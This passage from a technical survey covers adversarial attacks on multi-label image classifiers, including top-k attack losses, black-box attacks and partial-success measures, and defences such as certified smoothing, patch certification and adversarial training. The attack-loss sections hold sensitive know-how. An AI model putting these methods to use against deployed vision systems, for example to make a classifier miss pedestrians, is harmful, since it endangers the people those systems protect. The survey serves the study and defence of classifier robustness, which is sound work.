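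This competition is weaker than the competition between softmax classes. Take the earlier photograph, with logits of 2 for person, 2 for bicycle and −3 for car, and suppose the model returns the top two labels. Subtracting 4 from every logit emptied the thresholded model's output, but it has no effect here because the labels keep their order. Raising the bicycle logit to 6 sharply raises the softmax cross-entropy on person, but the model still returns both person and bicycle. It would drop person only if it returned a single label. The standard loss therefore still fails, and the attacker needs a loss that accounts for the number of labels returned.

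### The untargeted loss

Hu and colleagues published the first attacks designed for top-k multi-label models in 2021, and Chen and colleagues still cite them as related work in their 2026 paper on hiding single labels. The untargeted version aims to push every true label out of the top k, so that no true label scores above the (k+1)-th highest score overall. The loss measures how far the model is from that point:

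loss = max(0, max_{j∈Y} f_j − f_[k+1])

Here Y is the set of true labels, f_j is the score of label j on a scale from 0 to 1, and f_[k+1] is the (k+1)-th highest score among all labels. The attacker wants to lower this loss, unlike the cross-entropy.

Suppose a model with five labels gives scores of 0.9 for person, 0.8 for bicycle, 0.6 for car, 0.5 for bus and 0.3 for dog. Person and bicycle are true, and k = 2. The highest true score is 0.9 and the third-highest score overall is 0.6, so the loss is 0.3.

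With k = 1 and one true label y, the formula becomes

loss = max(0, f_y − max_{j≠y} f_j)

If y has the highest score, the second-highest score overall is the highest score among the other labels, so the two formulas agree. If another label already has the highest score, both formulas give zero. This is the ordinary single-label attack, which reduces the true class's lead over the highest-scoring other class to zero. With one true label and k = 5, the loss describes an attack on a single-label model whose output counts as correct whenever the true class is among its five highest-scoring classes.

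### Replacing a rank with an average

The loss is awkward to minimise directly because it depends on only two scores at a time, and the label in place k + 1 can change abruptly. In the example, the gradient initially lowers the score for person and raises the score for car. If the attacker could move the scores independently, following the gradient would bring person, bicycle and car together at about 0.77. The loss would then be zero, but the scores for bus and dog would not have changed, so at least one true label would still be in the top two.

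Hu and colleagues replace a loss that depends on a single ranked score with an average. They measure how far each label's score lies below the highest true score, and set the gap to zero for any label that scores higher. In the example, the gaps are 0 for person, 0.1 for bicycle, 0.3 for car, 0.4 for bus and 0.6 for dog. With L labels, the original loss equals the (L − k)-th largest gap, which here is the third largest, 0.3. The average of the L − k largest gaps is (0.6 + 0.4 + 0.3)/3 ≈ 0.43. This average is always at least as large as the smallest gap in it, which is the original loss, so lowering the average also limits it.

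The average is easier to optimise because it needs no sorting. It equals the minimum, over one extra number λ, of

λ + (1/(L − k)) · Σ_j max(0, max_{y∈Y} f_y − f_j − λ)

The attack adds a penalty on the size of the perturbation and adjusts the image and λ together by gradient descent. Only labels with gaps above λ contribute. λ rises when more than L − k labels contribute and falls when fewer do. In the example, a λ of 0.2 selects car, bus and dog, so the attack lowers person and raises all three. The formula is convex in the scores but not in the pixels, because the network that maps pixels to scores is not convex.

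The table compares the original loss and the average for several sets of scores:

| Person, bicycle, car, bus, dog | True labels in the top two | Original loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.50, 0.30 | both | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 0.90, 0.40, 0.60, 0.50, 0.30 | person | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.77, 0.77, 0.77, 0.50, 0.30 | at least one | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.45, 0.40, 0.60, 0.50, 0.30 | none | 0 | 0.07 |

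The average doesn't stall at the three-way tie, but it reaches zero only when no label scores below the highest-scoring true label, which is more than the attacker needs. The algorithm therefore checks the model's output after each step and stops as soon as the attack succeeds. Neither loss accounts for partial success. In the second row, the bicycle has left the top two, yet both losses are higher than at the start.

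### The targeted loss

A targeted attack chooses k false labels that must fill all the places. Hu and colleagues subtract the chosen labels' total score from the total of the k highest scores:

loss = Σ_{i=1..k} f_[i] − Σ_{j∈T} f_j

where T is the set of chosen labels. No k labels can have a larger total than the top k, so the loss is never negative, and it reaches zero when the chosen labels hold all the top places. If the attacker chooses bus and dog, the example gives (0.9 + 0.8) − (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.9.

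The same trick removes the sorting here too. The loss equals the minimum over λ of

Σ_{j∈T} max(0, λ − f_j) + Σ_{j∉T} max(0, f_j − λ)

With λ = 0.7, the terms are 0.2 for bus, 0.4 for dog, 0.2 for person and 0.1 for bicycle, which again add up to 0.9. The sum has the same form as the penalty in the multi-label Carlini–Wagner attack, except that the threshold can move, so the attacker only has to separate the chosen labels from the rest, at any score.

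### The 2021 results

Hu and colleagues tested the attacks on an Inception v3 network for Pascal VOC 2012 and a ResNet-50 for COCO, using 1,000 correctly predicted images from each dataset. No earlier untargeted attack suited this task, so they adapted kFool, an extension of DeepFool that pushes a single true class out of the top k, by aiming it at the true label with the highest score. The table gives the untargeted success rates.

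| k | VOC: kFool | VOC: Hu and colleagues | COCO: kFool | COCO: Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93.7% | 99.6% | 61.4% | 100% |
| 5 | 93.5% | 99.3% | 65.2% | 100% |
| 10 | 88.7% | 98.3% | 68.1% | 100% |

The new attack also changed the images much less. Successful kFool perturbations were three to eight times as large on Pascal VOC and 11 to 28 times as large on COCO. But kFool was a weak baseline. When Su and colleagues repeated the COCO test in 2024 with k = 3, an adapted version of PGD succeeded 90.4% of the time, compared with 60.8% for kFool. The PGD perturbations were still about 11 times as large as those from Hu and colleagues' attack.

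COCO was probably easier to attack than Pascal VOC because its images have more false labels that could replace the true ones. At k = 10, ten false labels have to outscore all the true ones. The average Pascal VOC image has about 19 false labels, while the average COCO image has about 76.

Hu and colleagues also trained universal perturbations on 3,000 COCO images and tested them on 1,000 others. A single perturbation succeeded on 86.5% of the test images at k = 1 and 80.5% at k = 3. The universal version of kFool succeeded on 63.9% and 73.2%, with perturbations at least three times as large.

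The targeted attack used one of three sets of target labels: the k false labels with the highest scores, k random false labels, or the k false labels with the lowest scores. The comparison method was an adaptation of Song and colleagues' Rank I.

| Chosen labels | k | VOC: Rank I | VOC: Hu and colleagues | COCO: Rank I | COCO: Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring | 3 | 96.2% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% |
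| Highest-scoring | 10 | 84.2% | 86.4% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Random | 3 | 86.0% | 89.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Random | 10 | 67.7% | 76.4% | 84.2% | 94.5% |
| Lowest-scoring | 3 | 68.0% | 75.8% | 90.0% | 91.4% |
| Lowest-scoring | 10 | 39.1% | 57.0% | 59.0% | 73.1% |

The advantage is largest when the attacker has to raise ten labels from the bottom of the ranking. That fits the design of the losses, because Rank I works on one badly placed pair at a time while the new loss pushes every misplaced label. The low rates in the last row mostly reflect the tight L2 limit of 2. Raising the limit to 10 increased the new attack's rate to about 95% on both collections.

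### When the attacker assumes the wrong k

An attacker may not know how many labels a system will return. Hu and colleagues ran their untargeted attack with k = 3 and then looked at longer outputs from the same models:

| Labels the system returns | VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.6% | 100% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 26.5% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 3.9% |

The collapse occurs because the attack is designed to keep the perturbation small and stops once the true labels are outside the top three. It therefore usually leaves them in fourth or fifth place, so a system that returns five labels still includes them.

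Returning more labels is not much of a defence, however, because an attacker who is unsure of k can assume a large value. A label outside the top ten is also outside the top five and the top three, so an attack built for k = 10 also covers smaller values. Assuming k = 10 instead of k = 3 made the average perturbation only about 24% larger on Pascal VOC and 20% larger on COCO, and the attack still succeeded at least 98.3% of the time. The attacker has a serious problem only if the output might contain more labels than the largest k they can feasibly attack.

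### Giving credit for partial success

Su and colleagues object to scoring these attacks only as success or failure. In their example, an image has true labels 2, 3 and 4, and the model returns three labels. One perturbation makes it return 1, 2 and 3, and another makes it return 4, 5 and 6. Hu and colleagues' success formula, as printed, counts both as successes because replacing one true label is enough in this case, even though the first leaves two true labels in the output and the second leaves one. If the first perturbation is smaller, an attacker using this measure would prefer it.

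Their replacement is based on the Jaccard index, which measures how much two sets overlap. The degree of failure is

|Y ∩ Ŷ_k| / min(|Y|, k)

where Ŷ_k is the set of labels the model returns after the attack. The first perturbation scores 2/3 and the second 1/3. The usual Jaccard index divides by the number of labels in either set, which would make failed attacks look good when k is large. If an image has one true label and it stays in the top ten, the usual index is only 0.1, but the version with the minimum is 1, a complete failure.

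The soft success rate is 1 minus the average degree of failure. For targeted attacks, it instead reflects the share of the chosen labels that reach the top k. The table gives some results from Su and colleagues, who limited most attacks, including their own and that of Hu and colleagues, to 300 steps.

| Test | Attack | Complete success | Soft success |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, untargeted, k = 3 | kFool | 60.8% | 83.2% |
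| COCO, untargeted, k = 3 | Hu and colleagues | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| VOC, ten lowest-scoring false labels | Rank I | 14.7% | 40.2% |
| VOC, ten lowest-scoring false labels | Hu and colleagues | 36.4% | 76.8% |
| VOC, ten highest-scoring false labels | Carlini–Wagner | 10.0% | 74.9% |
| VOC, ten highest-scoring false labels | Hu and colleagues | 75.3% | 96.3% |

The untargeted results settle the earlier doubt about whether Hu and colleagues' attack removes all the true labels, because a soft rate of 99.9% means almost none remain in the output. The complete success rates in the table must follow a stricter rule than the printed formula. That formula counts every image with a soft score above zero as a full success, so the soft rate could never exceed the complete success rate, yet it does in the table.

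The soft rate is most informative for the ten lowest-scoring labels. None of them is in the top ten before the attack, so a soft rate of 76.8% means that the attack moved nearly eight of them into the top ten on average, even though it moved all ten on little more than a third of the images.

The same measure, the soft rate, is misleading when the attack targets the ten highest-scoring false labels. If an image has one true label, its original top ten consists of that label and nine of the targets, so the unaltered image already scores 90%. With the Pascal VOC average of 1.43 true labels, unaltered images would score about 86%. The Carlini–Wagner attack's 74.9% is therefore probably worse than leaving the images alone. The results don't include soft rates for the unaltered images, which are needed for comparison.

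Su and colleagues also built an attack around the new measure. It gives every true label its own constraint, instead of working on the highest-scoring true label, and records how badly each constraint is violated. A constraint has full weight while its violation is below a limit τ, and above that its weight is τ divided by the violation. The limit starts at 0.01, grows by 1% after each step that improves the objective, and shrinks after each step that doesn't. As it grows, the hardest labels gradually regain weight. In untargeted tests on Pascal VOC, this raised complete success from 95.5% to 97.1% at k = 3 and from 87.9% to 91.4% at k = 10, with perturbations of about the same size.

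A further set of constraints requires every true label's probability to fall below 0.5, because a label can leave the top k without losing much of its score. On NUS-WIDE with k = 3, Hu and colleagues' attack succeeded completely on 96.3% of images, but about a fifth of the true labels still had probabilities of at least 0.5, so a model with the same scores and a threshold of 0.5 would have returned them. Su and colleagues cut that share to about 1%.

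### Attacking the top k without gradients

Hu and colleagues' attack needs full access to the model, and they left black-box versions for later work. *GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a black-box attack that needs only the scores the model returns and doesn't train a substitute model. It covers both untargeted and targeted attacks on the top K labels.

The attack searches the decision boundary, the set of images where a slight change to the image can alter the top K labels in the way the attacker wants. It first uses estimated gradients to find a good starting point on the boundary. It then estimates the boundary's direction at that point and uses the boundary's geometry to find points on it that are closer to the original image.

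Estimating the gradient is much easier with scores than with labels alone. For a targeted attack, an attacker can track the lowest score among the chosen labels minus the highest score among the others. In the example with bus and dog, this margin starts at 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6, and the attack succeeds once it is above zero. The attacker can try small random changes to the image and approximate the gradient by averaging them, weighting each change by how far it moves the margin. An attacker who sees only the returned labels would learn nothing from most of these queries, because the top K would stay the same.

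Reza and colleagues tested the method on single-label ImageNet models and multi-label Pascal VOC models. It worked on both, but the multi-label tests covered only targeted attacks, so they don't show how easily an attacker without gradients could push every true label out of the top K. The success rate also falls as K grows, as it did for Hu and colleagues' targeted attack, because each extra place requires another chosen label to outscore all the labels the attacker didn't choose.

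## What a robustness claim has to specify

Robust accuracy, the usual measure for single-label models, has no multi-label equivalent until someone defines a successful attack. The following table illustrates why, using invented figures for two models tested on the same photographs with the same budget and threshold. Each cell gives the share of photographs on which the attack fails.

| Attacker's aim (invented results) | Model A | Model B |
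|---|---|---|
| Hide at least one true label | 70% | 45% |
| Hide every true label | 85% | 90% |
| Add at least one false label | 30% | 60% |
| Cause any error | 25% | 40% |

Model A suits a car that must not miss a single pedestrian, while Model B suits an alarm system that must avoid false alarms. If each developer published only the most favorable row, both could claim to have the more robust model.

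Real results vary as widely. When Liu and colleagues ran PGD against ML-LIW on NUS-WIDE, the attack succeeded on every image when the model had to report three labels, on 57.3% when it had to report 17, and on 2.0% when it had to report 65. The same model under the same attack therefore has a robust accuracy of 0%, 43% or 98%, depending on how many labels it has to report.

### Four things to state

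A claim about a multi-label model has to give:

- **The aim:** which labels the attacker wants to change, in which direction, and whether the others must stay the same.
- **The output rule:** a threshold and its value, or the top k labels and the value of k.
- **The budget:** the norm, the size of the largest allowed change, and what the attacker knows about the model.
- **The measure:** how the evaluator scores a partly wrong output (by exact match, Hamming loss or the Jaccard index, for example), and what unaltered images score.

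*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case in which two models swap ranks. CLIP labels an image by comparing it with short text descriptions, so it can use labels it never saw in training. Lu and colleagues took versions of CLIP trained on attacked single-label images and tested them on COCO. The table compares their method, UCAT, with an earlier one, TeCoA. Mean average precision (mAP) scores the ranking of all the labels, while F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is calculated here from only the top three labels.

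| L∞ budget | TeCoA, mAP | UCAT, mAP | TeCoA, F1 | UCAT, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 27.9 | 29.3 | 25.2 | 31.8 |
| 4/255 | 17.6 | 14.6 | 19.9 | 21.6 |

UCAT leads on both measures at the smaller budget. At the larger one, TeCoA has the better mAP and UCAT the better F1.

An experimental claim also has to name the attack, because a weak attack makes any model look robust. Lu and colleagues ran a second test with an attack they describe as stronger, PGD on the binary cross-entropy. TeCoA's F1 was higher under this attack at a budget of 1/255 (39.6) than on unaltered photographs (34.1), and its mAP rose from 38.9 to 42.1 when the budget doubled. As in van Thiel's tests at large budgets, the attack must have missed more damaging perturbations. One possible reason is that the loss does not match the output rule. Binary cross-entropy compares each score with a fixed threshold, so an attack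 can raise the loss by shifting many scores together without changing the top three.

### Certifying a set of labels

A certificate avoids the problem of weak attacks because it covers every perturbation within the budget. Randomised smoothing is a common way to get one. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most frequent answer. A small perturbation shifts the noisy copies only slightly, so it can change the frequency of each answer by only a limited amount. For a single-label model, this can prove that the predicted class stays the same.

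Jia, Qu and Gong (2022), in *MultiGuard*, extended the method to sets of labels. Their base model returns k′ labels for each noisy copy. The probability of a label is the chance that it is among those k′ labels, and the smoothed model g returns the k labels with the highest probabilities. If Y is the set of true labels, the certificate has the form

|Y ∩ g_k(x + δ)| ≥ e for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ R

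In words, at least e true labels stay in the output, whatever the attacker does within an L2 budget of R.

To find e, suppose that fewer than e true labels remain. At least s = k − e + 1 of the k places then hold false labels. This can happen only if the s-th most probable false label is at least as probable as the e-th most probable true label. The theorem rules this out when

max{Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_e) − R/σ), max_u (k′/u) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(P_u/k′) − R/σ)} > min{Φ(Φ⁻¹(q_s) + R/σ), min_v (k′/v) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(Q_v/k′) + R/σ)}

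Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. p_e is a lower bound on the pre-attack probability of the e-th most probable true label, and q_s is an upper bound on the pre-attack probability of the s-th most probable false label. The first term on each side limits how far an attack can move the probability of one label. The second term does the same for a group of labels, where P_u is the total for u true labels from the e-th downward and Q_v is the total for v false labels from the s-th upward. The certificate uses the largest e that meets the condition. With one true label and k = k′ = 1, it becomes the standard single-label guarantee.

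Certifying labels one at a time is weaker because it leaves out the group terms. Suppose k′ = 1, k = 2 and R = σ. The true labels, person and bicycle, each have a probability of 0.45, and the false labels, bus and car, each have 0.05. When person is considered alone, its probability could fall to 0.13 and that of bus could rise to 0.26, so bicycle and bus might take both places. The same could happen to bicycle, so neither true label gets a certificate.

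Removing both true labels is harder, however, because a single perturbation has to put both false labels above them. The total for person and bicycle can't fall from 0.90 to less than 0.61, so at least one of them keeps a probability of at least 0.30. The total for bus and car can't rise above 0.39, so at least one of them stays below 0.20. At least one true label therefore remains.

Jia and colleagues tested 500 images each from Pascal VOC 2007, COCO and NUS-WIDE, with ASL as the base model. They estimated the probabilities from 1,000 noisy copies of each image, at a confidence level of 99.9%. The table gives the certified results for Pascal VOC 2007 with R = σ = 0.5, k′ = 1 and k = 3.

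| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying each label separately | 24.3% | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| MultiGuard without the group terms | 23.6% | 48.8% | 31.8% |
| MultiGuard | 31.3% | 66.4% | 42.6% |

Certified precision is e/k and certified recall is e divided by the number of true labels, each averaged over the images. The precision looks low partly because the model always returns three labels, so an image with one true label can't score above 33%. MultiGuard guarantees an average of 0.94 true labels per image, compared with 0.73 for separate certificates. It also did better on the other two collections, where k′ = 3 and k = 10.

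This claim is fully specified. The attacker has unlimited knowledge and wants to push true labels out of the top three, the L2 budget is 0.5, and the measure is the share of true labels guaranteed to stay there. But the budget is very small. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 448-by-448 photograph (the usual input size for ASL), moves each pixel value by about a sixth of a brightness level. More noise extends the guarantee to larger changes but makes the model less accurate on unaltered images.

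The certificate also guarantees that a certain number of labels will be predicted correctly, but not which ones. If a photograph shows a pedestrian and a traffic light, an attacker can still make the classifier miss the pedestrian without violating a certificate for one label.

### A certificate that depends on the aim

*PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) certifies thresholded models against a patch, a small region that the attacker can place anywhere and fill with any pixels. The defence covers parts of the image with masks, chosen so that at least one hides the patch wherever it is. If a label's decision is right under every pair of masks, no patch can change that decision.

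The basic version certifies each label separately, which can understate robustness because a single patch can't be in two places at once. In the paper's example, a patch in the bottom left corner could hide a dog and a bicycle, and only a patch near the top could hide the people. None of the three labels can be certified on its own, but any single patch leaves at least one of them detected, so the certified recall is 1/3 instead of zero.

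The table gives the certified average precision on COCO for a patch covering up to 2% of the image. On unaltered images, the defended model scored 85.3%.

| What the certificate assumes | Certified average precision |
|---|---|
| Each label certified separately | 41.8% |
| Worst location for hiding and worst location for adding, even if they differ | 44.9% |
| One patch, placed to hide as many labels as possible | 46.0% |
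| One patch, placed to add as many labels as possible | 49.5% |

The certified figure is 3.5 points higher when the attacker wants to add labels than when it wants to hide them. Jacob and colleagues attribute the difference to the measure. A missed label lowers both precision and recall, while a false label lowers only precision. The difference therefore doesn't show that the model resists false labels better.

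The protection is also slow. With the default 36 masks, the median time per image rose from 31 milliseconds to 5.7 seconds.

### When one perturbation harms several labels

Yang, Han and Zhang proposed measuring attackability by counting flipped labels. They later studied why an attack can flip many labels at once in some models. In *Attack Transferability Characterization for Adversarially Robust Multi-label Classification*, they argue that learning label correlations makes a model more accurate on ordinary inputs but easier to attack.

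Suppose two labels each have a margin of 1, and each margin's gradient has length 1. A perturbation of length 1 brings both labels to the threshold if the gradients point the same way, but a length of 1.41 is needed if they are perpendicular. When a classifier learns that two labels are correlated, their gradients tend to align, so an attack on one label transfers to the other.

For a linear model with a hinge loss, Yang and colleagues show that an attack with L2 budget ε can raise the total loss by at most ε times

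C = max over sets S of labels of ‖Σ_{j∈S} ∇m_j‖₂

where m_j is the margin of label j. With 16 labels and gradients of length 1, C is 16 if all the gradients point the same way and 4 if they are all perpendicular. The same alignment reduces another term in their theory, which limits how much worse the model does on new data than on its training data. This gives the trade-off between accuracy and resistance to attack, although both results are upper bounds and don't prove that every correlated model is vulnerable.

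Their remedy adds a penalty to the training loss, λ times the average over the training inputs of

φ(x) = max over sets S of labels of ‖Σ_{j∈S} ∇m_j / max(exp(m_j), α)‖₂

The division gives more weight to labels with small or negative margins, which need the most correction, and α stops any weight from becoming too large. A greedy search approximates the maximum, as in their earlier work.

The trade-off measurements used a linear model on 966 intrusive phone apps with 16 labels, and an attack with an L2 budget of 0.05. Alignment is the average absolute cosine between the labels' weight vectors. Micro F1 pools all the decisions, so common labels dominate, while macro F1 gives every label equal weight.

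| λ | Alignment | Micro F1, unaltered | Micro F1, attacked | Macro F1, unaltered | Macro F1, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

The strongest penalty is worthwhile by micro F1, which rises by 0.19 under attack and falls by 0.06 on unaltered apps. But macro F1 rises by only 0.09 under attack and falls by 0.20 on unaltered apps, so performance probably drops most on rare labels.

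The penalty also shrinks the gradients, so lower alignment can't explain all of the improvement. But treating the labels jointly does seem to help. Under attack, the joint penalty reached a micro F1 of 0.53, compared with 0.44 for a version that penalised each label's gradient separately. On Pascal VOC 2012, with a budget of 0.1, the joint penalty reached 0.61 and the separate version 0.54.

This defence is designed to stop an attacker who wants to flip as many labels as possible. Correlated labels hinder an attacker who wants to hide one label and keep the rest, so making the labels less aligned could help that attacker. Yang and colleagues did not test this.

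### What to train against

Adversarial training raises the same question about the attacker's aim. At each step, the developer attacks the training images and then adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss on them:

minimise over the weights the average of max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(x + δ, Y)

With a set of labels, the developer has to choose which errors the inner attack should cause.

Training only against hiding attacks could make false labels easier to add, because the model can lower its loss on those images by raising its scores for labels in general. The reweighted losses for rare labels carry the same risk. An attack that raises the binary cross-entropy across all labels, present and absent, can both hide true labels and add false ones, but it may use its perturbation budget on labels it has already flipped. Alternating between attacks with different aims would avoid relying on a single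 attack, but each one would have to be developed and tuned.

The available experiments don't settle the choice. *A Thorough Comparison Study on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) used PGD to train a chest X-ray classifier with six labels. The training helped against untargeted attacks, but the area under the ROC curve fell sharply as the attack budget grew. In a related field, *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021) trained separate detectors against attacks on object classes, on box positions, and on each object or class in turn. A similar comparison would be useful for attacks that hide labels and attacks that make them appear.

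A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that compares multi-label models trained to resist attacks with different aims. *The Demon is in Ambiguity* (2025) uses the fast gradient sign method and PGD to train a model that assigns several verbs to an image, but mainly to smooth its decision boundaries. The 2025 study of bird sounds focuses on how well models generalise to new conditions. Lu and colleagues tested models trained only on single-label images. *Noise-Adaptive Regularization for Robust Multi-Label Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2026) deals with robustness to wrong labels in the training data, not to attacks.

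*Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models combining images and text do well in some evaluations and poorly in others, depending on how they were adversarially trained. Its method trains two models together with different kinds of adversarial training, transfers what each learns to the other, and merges them into one. The merged model outperformed models trained individually. A developer could try the same with one model trained against hiding and another against showing, but the published tests don't cover that combination.
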